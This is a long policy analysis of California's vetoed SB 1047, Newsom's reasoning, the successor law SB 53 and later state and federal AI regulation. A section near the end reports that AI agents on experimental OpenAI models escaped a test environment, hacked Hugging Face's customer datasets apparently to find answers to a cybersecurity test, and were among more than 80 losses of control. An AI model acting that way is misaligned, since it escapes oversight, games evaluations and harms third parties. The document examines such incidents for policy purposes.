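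Andrew Ng's complaint was also more accurate than it might seem from the final text. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he warned that the Frontier Model Division could change the fine-tuning threshold so that the law covered small teams, who would then need auditors and lawyers. The text proposed in June let the division set that threshold from 2027, with no minimum cost. Ng exaggerated when he said it could do this "arbitrarily", because the regulations had to reflect the scientific literature and apply to the models that posed the greatest risk. The $10 million minimum removed the problem in August.

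Midha's objections were weaker. He asked whether the $100 million would include salaries, data and earlier training runs, and said startups would have to work this out. The definition counted only computing costs, so it clearly excluded salaries and the cost of acquiring data.

No academic group was likely to spend $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, so the claim that the bill would directly harm academics was false by August. Academics could still have lost access to a model that a company decided not to publish. Mowshowitz considered this a minor loss, because most academic work does not use the most advanced models and companies such as Anthropic give access to researchers who need it. But access through a company's servers would not help researchers who need to examine or alter the weights.

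The bill might also have protected the largest companies from slightly smaller competitors, because a fixed compliance cost is less of a burden for Google than for a company training its first $100 million model. Mowshowitz conceded that the rules could give leading developers some advantage this way, but expected it to be small compared with the cost of computing. Alexander estimated that safety testing would add less than 1% to the cost of training a GPT-5-level model, and noted that every large developer except Meta already did similar tests.

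### Did the threshold pick out the right models?

In May, Mowshowitz thought the bill would affect models at three companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and possibly one model that Meta was training. The Assembly committee wrote in June that the most advanced models used only about a tenth of the computing needed for the bill to cover them. SB 1047 would therefore probably have covered a handful of developers at most when it took effect. Others would have been covered later only if they spent over $100 million on a single model.

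Midha argued the opposite, that as computing became cheaper and methods more efficient, the threshold would "quickly expand to cover many more models". Cheaper computing would have let more companies afford 10^26 operations, but they would have remained exempt until they spent $100 million. More efficient methods would have taken models out of the bill's scope, because developers could have reached the same performance with less computing.

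That is a more serious problem for the bill's supporters than for startups. Mowshowitz defended computing cost as the best available proxy for dangerous capability. It determined only which models had to be tested for actual dangers. He preferred it to a threshold based on benchmarks, which developers can easily manipulate. The committee was less sure that the numbers would last. It noted that the European Union used a threshold of 10^25 operations, and thought a model of that size might one day be able to cause a critical harm.

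The proxy soon looked weaker. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its open-weight V3 model cost about $5.6 million and that the model performed about as well as leading closed models. Even if the full cost of developing V3 was several times higher, DeepSeek had come close to the leading models of 2024 for far less than the bill's $100 million threshold. V3's good benchmark scores do not show that it was dangerous.

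Mowshowitz replied in June that models below the threshold would lag behind larger ones, which is only partly reassuring. Tests on a larger model might reveal a danger, but that would not have stopped anyone from releasing the cheaper model. If a $500 million model could help people make biological weapons, and a $20 million model could do the same a year later, SB 1047 would have imposed no duties on the second developer. The similar-performance clause that Ball attacked in February would have covered both models.

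### Would companies have left California?

Midha said that most startups would "simply have to relocate" to friendlier states or countries. In his July letter to a16z and Y Combinator, Wiener (2024) rejected the claim that companies would leave because the bill covered only developers located in California. The final definition of a developer supports him, since it included anyone who trained a covered model and had no location requirement.

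Most startups had no reason to leave California because the bill gave them no duties, and moving would not have helped them if Meta stopped publishing its models. Mowshowitz pointed out that a model cannot be "open in Texas and closed in California". Both he and Alexander offered to bet against an exodus, though such a bet could not be settled after the veto. The prediction that companies would leave was not absurd in February, when Ball could not tell whether the bill applied only to Californian companies or to every model distributed in the state. Mowshowitz was still unsure about this in May, and even Alexander joked that the maker of a dangerous model could base itself in another state. Enforcing the law against a company with no staff or computers in California might also have been difficult.

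### Would the regulators have expanded their reach?

Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen warned that a new regulator looks for things to regulate, whatever its original job. Ball wrote that American agencies had stretched existing laws as far as they could for two decades, and gave nuclear power as an example of what strict enforcement can do to an industry. He expected the Frontier Model Division to lack expertise and to come under pressure from professions that AI threatened, including lawyers, teachers and doctors. Alexander also took the worry seriously, comparing it to the argument that courts had gradually stretched the Civil Rights Act beyond what anyone intended. He admitted that SB 1047 could be excellent or terrible depending on who interpreted it.

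The August amendments removed the division from the bill, and Mowshowitz said this made the objection moot. He regretted the change because he thought the government badly needed people who understood advanced AI.

Ball replied that the division survived "in all but name". This was largely true of its functions, most of which had moved to the Government Operations Agency. The agency's safety guidance would have been voluntary, but the bill required developers to consider it, and a company that ignored it might have struggled to persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care. Ball's prediction that the guidance would become "de facto rules" was therefore plausible.

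The agency could have used these powers to require more of the largest developers, but not to regulate small companies, because only the legislature could change the cost minimums. Lowering the operations threshold would have brought more models under the law only if 10^26 operations still cost over $100 million in 2027, which Mowshowitz thought very unlikely.

Ball expected the legislature to do so eventually. He thought the bill was "clearly setting the stage for future regulation", and gave as an example the annual compliance statement, which required each developer to assess how its safety plan might fail. He feared that open developers would in effect have to admit every year that their models were less secure than closed ones, giving officials a reason to restrict open models. In May, Mowshowitz had listed unwise expansion among the bill's real risks, but he thought the greater danger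 was having no law when a disaster came, because legislators would then rush to write a much harsher one without knowing what the companies had been doing.

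## Should the law regulate models or their uses, and what did the veto settle?

No amendment could have met Andrew Ng's objection to SB 1047, because he thought the bill regulated the wrong thing. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter to his newsletter's readers, Ng (2024) distinguished a technology, which has many possible uses, from an application, which serves a particular purpose. An electric motor is a technology that can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too feeble to be useful, and people would lose blenders and dialysis machines as well as bombs. Ng wanted regulators to set rules for blenders and ban some munitions, and to regulate AI by application in the same way. He accepted that some AI applications, such as those in healthcare, were risky.

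Ng credited two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, with the related claim that safety is not a property of a model. Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. Similarly, a persuasive email is harmless in a marketing campaign but harmful in a fraud, and nothing in the model that wrote it determines how it will be used. He added that users could get around the safeguards of both open and closed models, so no developer could ensure that its model would never cause harm.

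Mowshowitz drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He argued that once a capable model is available, people will use it for whatever it can do, and that forbidding a use won't stop terrorists or hostile governments. In his view, only the developer, acting before release, can prevent a catastrophe without massive intrusions into everybody else's affairs. He also expected future models to act on their own, in which case a rule addressed to users might apply to nobody.

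His second reply was that regulating uses would cost more, because such rules apply to every business that deploys AI, while SB 1047 would have applied to a handful of developers. He expected a growing list of things that deployers must ensure their AI does or doesn't do, often without the "reasonable care" standard that softened SB 1047, and he pointed to the European Union's AI Act as the template. Ball was even more worried about this approach. He noted that an order from Newsom already required businesses seeking California state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI.

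Ng's comparison works well for harms that depend on the setting, such as a hiring tool that discriminates. It works less well where the model supplies what an attacker lacks. A sufficiently capable model might teach someone how to build a bomb, which a motor can't do. But Mowshowitz overstated the opposite case when he wrote that danger is "absolutely" a property of models, because the same weights are more dangerous with internet access and without safeguards. The two approaches are also compatible, since nothing in SB 1047 would have stopped California from regulating uses as well.

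### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024) largely sided with Ng in his 29 September veto message to the State Senate. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a company used its system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it would hold large models to strict standards even when they performed "the most basic functions".

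Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before regulating AI, and thought the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he wanted the rules to be based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

Mowshowitz replied that the bill did not restrict functions at all. In his account, a developer had to determine whether a model was safe to release, and after that, "you're in the clear". He was right about functions, but "in the clear" goes too far, because the developer's annual duties would have continued for as long as the model was in use. Mowshowitz thought Newsom's preference for regulating uses was wrong, and that the governor did not understand the problem, was acting as if he didn't, or both. He called it "Obvious Nonsense"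 to refuse to make the biggest developers publish their safety plans on the grounds that smaller ones would not have to.

### Was that why he vetoed it?

Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom had vetoed the bill for being too narrow. Less than two weeks earlier, the governor had worried in public about its "chilling effect", which Mowshowitz took as concern for small developers. In his veto message, Newsom complained that the bill left small models alone. Wiener saw the same contradiction, and said Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Mowshowitz thought Newsom would have been more likely to veto a broader bill. He suggested instead that Newsom feared for the industry, that lobbyists had persuaded him, or that he was protecting his presidential ambitions.

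This is inference about motive. Newsom certainly faced political pressure. Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening on a state bill, as Pho (2026) recalled in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. But pressure for a veto doesn't prove that pressure decided it. Newsom also gave the first of the three explanations openly, warning in his veto message of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". The veto's supporters understood it the same way. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him for stopping a bill that "would have stifled AI innovation" and did not ask for a broader one.

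Ball was the only person Mowshowitz could find who took any of Newsom's veto message at face value, and he apparently believed only the part about wanting to regulate AI more in future. Mowshowitz also suggested that Newsom had probably announced the veto during a San Francisco 49ers game so that fewer people would notice.

### What the poll and the share prices can show

Mowshowitz thought Newsom wanted a quiet veto because the bill was popular. The AI Policy Institute, which had published earlier polls favorable to the bill, worded a new poll with Ball and randomized the order of the arguments. The result was 62% to 25% in favor, close to the institute's previous 59% to 20%. Majorities of Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%) supported the bill.

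The agreement between the two results is good evidence that slanted wording did not produce AIPI's earlier result. It is weaker evidence that voters wanted this particular law, because few had followed the issue and most were reacting to a short description. Mowshowitz conceded both this and Ball's point that a popular bill can be bad.

Mowshowitz also cited share prices as evidence. On 17 September, the day of the "chilling effect" remarks, the odds that the bill would become law fell from 46% to 20% on Polymarket, a betting site, but the shares of Nvidia, Google, Meta and Microsoft did not noticeably react. They did not move much on the Monday after the veto either, although storm damage to the quartz mines at Spruce Pine, which supply the chip industry, complicated that day's trading. Mowshowitz concluded that investors did not expect SB 1047 to substantially affect the AI industry, because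 a big drop in AI progress would have hurt Nvidia.

The test can detect only very large effects. Suppose investors expected the law to reduce Nvidia's value by 5%. A fall of 26 percentage points in the odds of the bill becoming law should then have raised the shares by 0.26 × 5%, or 1.3%, and a veto when those odds stood at 20% should have added another 1%. Nvidia's shares often moved more than that on an ordinary day. The company was worth roughly $3 trillion, so even an expected loss of $150 billion could have gone undetected. Ball also thought the veto was obvious after Newsom's remarks and that the betting markets had too few traders to be reliable. If investors had expected a veto all along, the share price would have changed little. Mowshowitz asked why, if the veto was obvious, nobody had taken the free money on Polymarket.

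Share prices are even weaker evidence of how the bill would have affected the people critics said they were defending. Startups have no public share price, and the value of a free model goes mostly to its users. Mowshowitz himself suggested that Meta's investors might be pleased if the company stopped giving its models away, so a law that ended open releases could have raised Meta's share price while hurting everyone who built on Llama.

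### The law that Newsom did sign

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, would help lead an expert group on AI rules with Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Mowshowitz took Li's role as a sign that a16z "did get to Newsom in the end" and that rules on uses would follow. The group's June 2025 report instead recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", under which developers design and disclose their own precautions and the state checks their claims. Wiener then rewrote his new bill, SB 53, around those recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

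SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, regulates developers and their models. It keeps SB 1047's computing threshold but replaces the cost minimum with a test of the developer's revenue.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Models over 10^26 FLOP; main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
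| Safety plan | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | None |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The maximum fine for a first violation involving a $140 million model thus falls from $14 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators had given up safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The revenue test also creates a gap that SB 1047 did not have, because a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell could train a very large model and avoid the main duties.

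The best evidence for Mowshowitz's reading of the veto is that Newsom later signed a law limited to the largest models, after saying that such a law would give false security. But Newsom had also said that he wanted expert advice first, and he got it and followed it. The simplest explanation for both decisions is that he objected more to the liability and the burden on industry than to the size threshold.

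Other states copied the approach. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The act requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By October 2026, Illinois had also enacted a frontier law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). a16z continued to oppose such laws and helped fund Leading the Future, a political action committee whose first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly.

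### An accident during testing

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California later sued OpenAI, alleging that about 700 agents carried out the attack over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

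A law covering only deployed applications would have missed this attack, because OpenAI had not released the models and no customer had built anything with them. The incident still partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, because the circumstances of the test made the models much more dangerous. According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards during such experiments and ran these in a flawed environment without proper oversight. But the developer controlled all of those circumstances, which is why Mowshowitz wanted the law to start with developers.

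SB 53 did not cover the attack either. The act makes a loss of control over a model reportable only if someone dies or is injured, and a model's deception of its developer reportable only under narrow conditions. According to Pho, the state said the hack fell below the reporting threshold. Wiener told him that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047.

SB 1047 would probably have covered it, because the bill's definition of a safety incident required only a higher risk of critical harm, not actual injury. OpenAI would then have had to tell the Attorney General. This might not have mattered much for the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed voluntarily, but it could have mattered more for other incidents. The state's lawyers allege that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing and had made only 27 of them public.

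Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. He is asking for court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, though the court might count differently. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The suit gives some support to those who said in 2024 that existing law already covered reckless developers. But it also shows a gap in their argument, because Bonta is still trying to get from OpenAI the kind of information that SB 1047 would have required it to record and report.

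OpenAI had opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53. In August 2026 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It was the first major lab to call for changes to the law, though its request was fairly narrow. Its definition of an incident covers conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

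Ball's position also shifted, though perhaps less. He advised on *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, and has since joined OpenAI. The study called the law "a critical first step" and recommended fuller incident reporting and a stronger system of outside assessment. Ball may not agree with everything in it, but the law's purpose of producing evidence before legislators go further fits what he was asking for in 2024.

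### Did opponents get something worse?

Mowshowitz predicted in his veto post that SB 1047 would "come back 'wrong'" rather than stronger, as a set of rules on how AI is used that would burden small companies and open models while doing nothing about catastrophic risk. He called this "reasonably likely" and potentially "one of the biggest regulatory own goals in history". He also listed ways things might still turn out well, such as Newsom's advisers changing their minds.

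The prediction was wrong about SB 1047's direct successor, SB 53, which regulates large models and requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have. By their own standards, a16z and the bill's other opponents benefited from the veto.

California has meanwhile passed many rules on uses. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes several from this year's session. SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. SB 1119 requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots and lets injured children or their parents sue. AB 1405 and SB 813 set up a state-recognized system for auditing AI. Mowshowitz was right that rules on uses spread widely. The employment law applies to far more businesses than SB 1047 would have, and CalChamber complained of its "overly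 broad definitions".

It is much less clear that the veto caused them. Newsom was already signing such bills before he vetoed SB 1047, and labor unions would have wanted a law on automated firing anyway. These laws also deal with harms that SB 1047 did not cover. A safety plan for preventing biological attacks does not help a worker fired by software. Mowshowitz's warning holds only if SB 1047 would have satisfied the demand for AI legislation, and there is little reason to think it would have.

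One of his narrower warnings held up better. Shortly before the veto, Newsom had signed AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Mowshowitz called this "potentially a huge problem", mainly because companies would have to reveal that they had used material without permission. *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law. xAI objected on trade-secret grounds, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

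### Washington's attempts to override the states

Federal politicians have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws. The next month, the Attorney General created a unit to challenge such laws in court and announced it in the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026).

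Trump's order singled out only one state law, Colorado's SB 24-205, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). That law regulates uses, imposing duties on both developers and deployers of AI for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring, to prevent discrimination. xAI sued over it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, saying that laws like Colorado's force AI models "to produce false results or promote ideological bias". Colorado enacted the law in May 2024, four months before the veto, so the veto did not cause it. But the resistance to it supports Mowshowitz's view that rules on uses would provoke at least as much resistance as rules on models.

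Congress has considered setting national rules for advanced models in exchange for limits on state rules. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte followed in July with the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for incident reports, risk assessments and independent audits, with duties varying by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

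Senate negotiators went further in September. Relying on a Reuters report, Stan (2026) wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models, and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. SB 1047 also contained a duty of care and a ban on unsafe releases, but the Attorney General would have had to go to court to enforce them. By mid-September, the senators had published no text and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests. At the end of the month, executives of the leading AI companies met Trump in Washington and endorsed a plan under which the industry would largely regulate itself.
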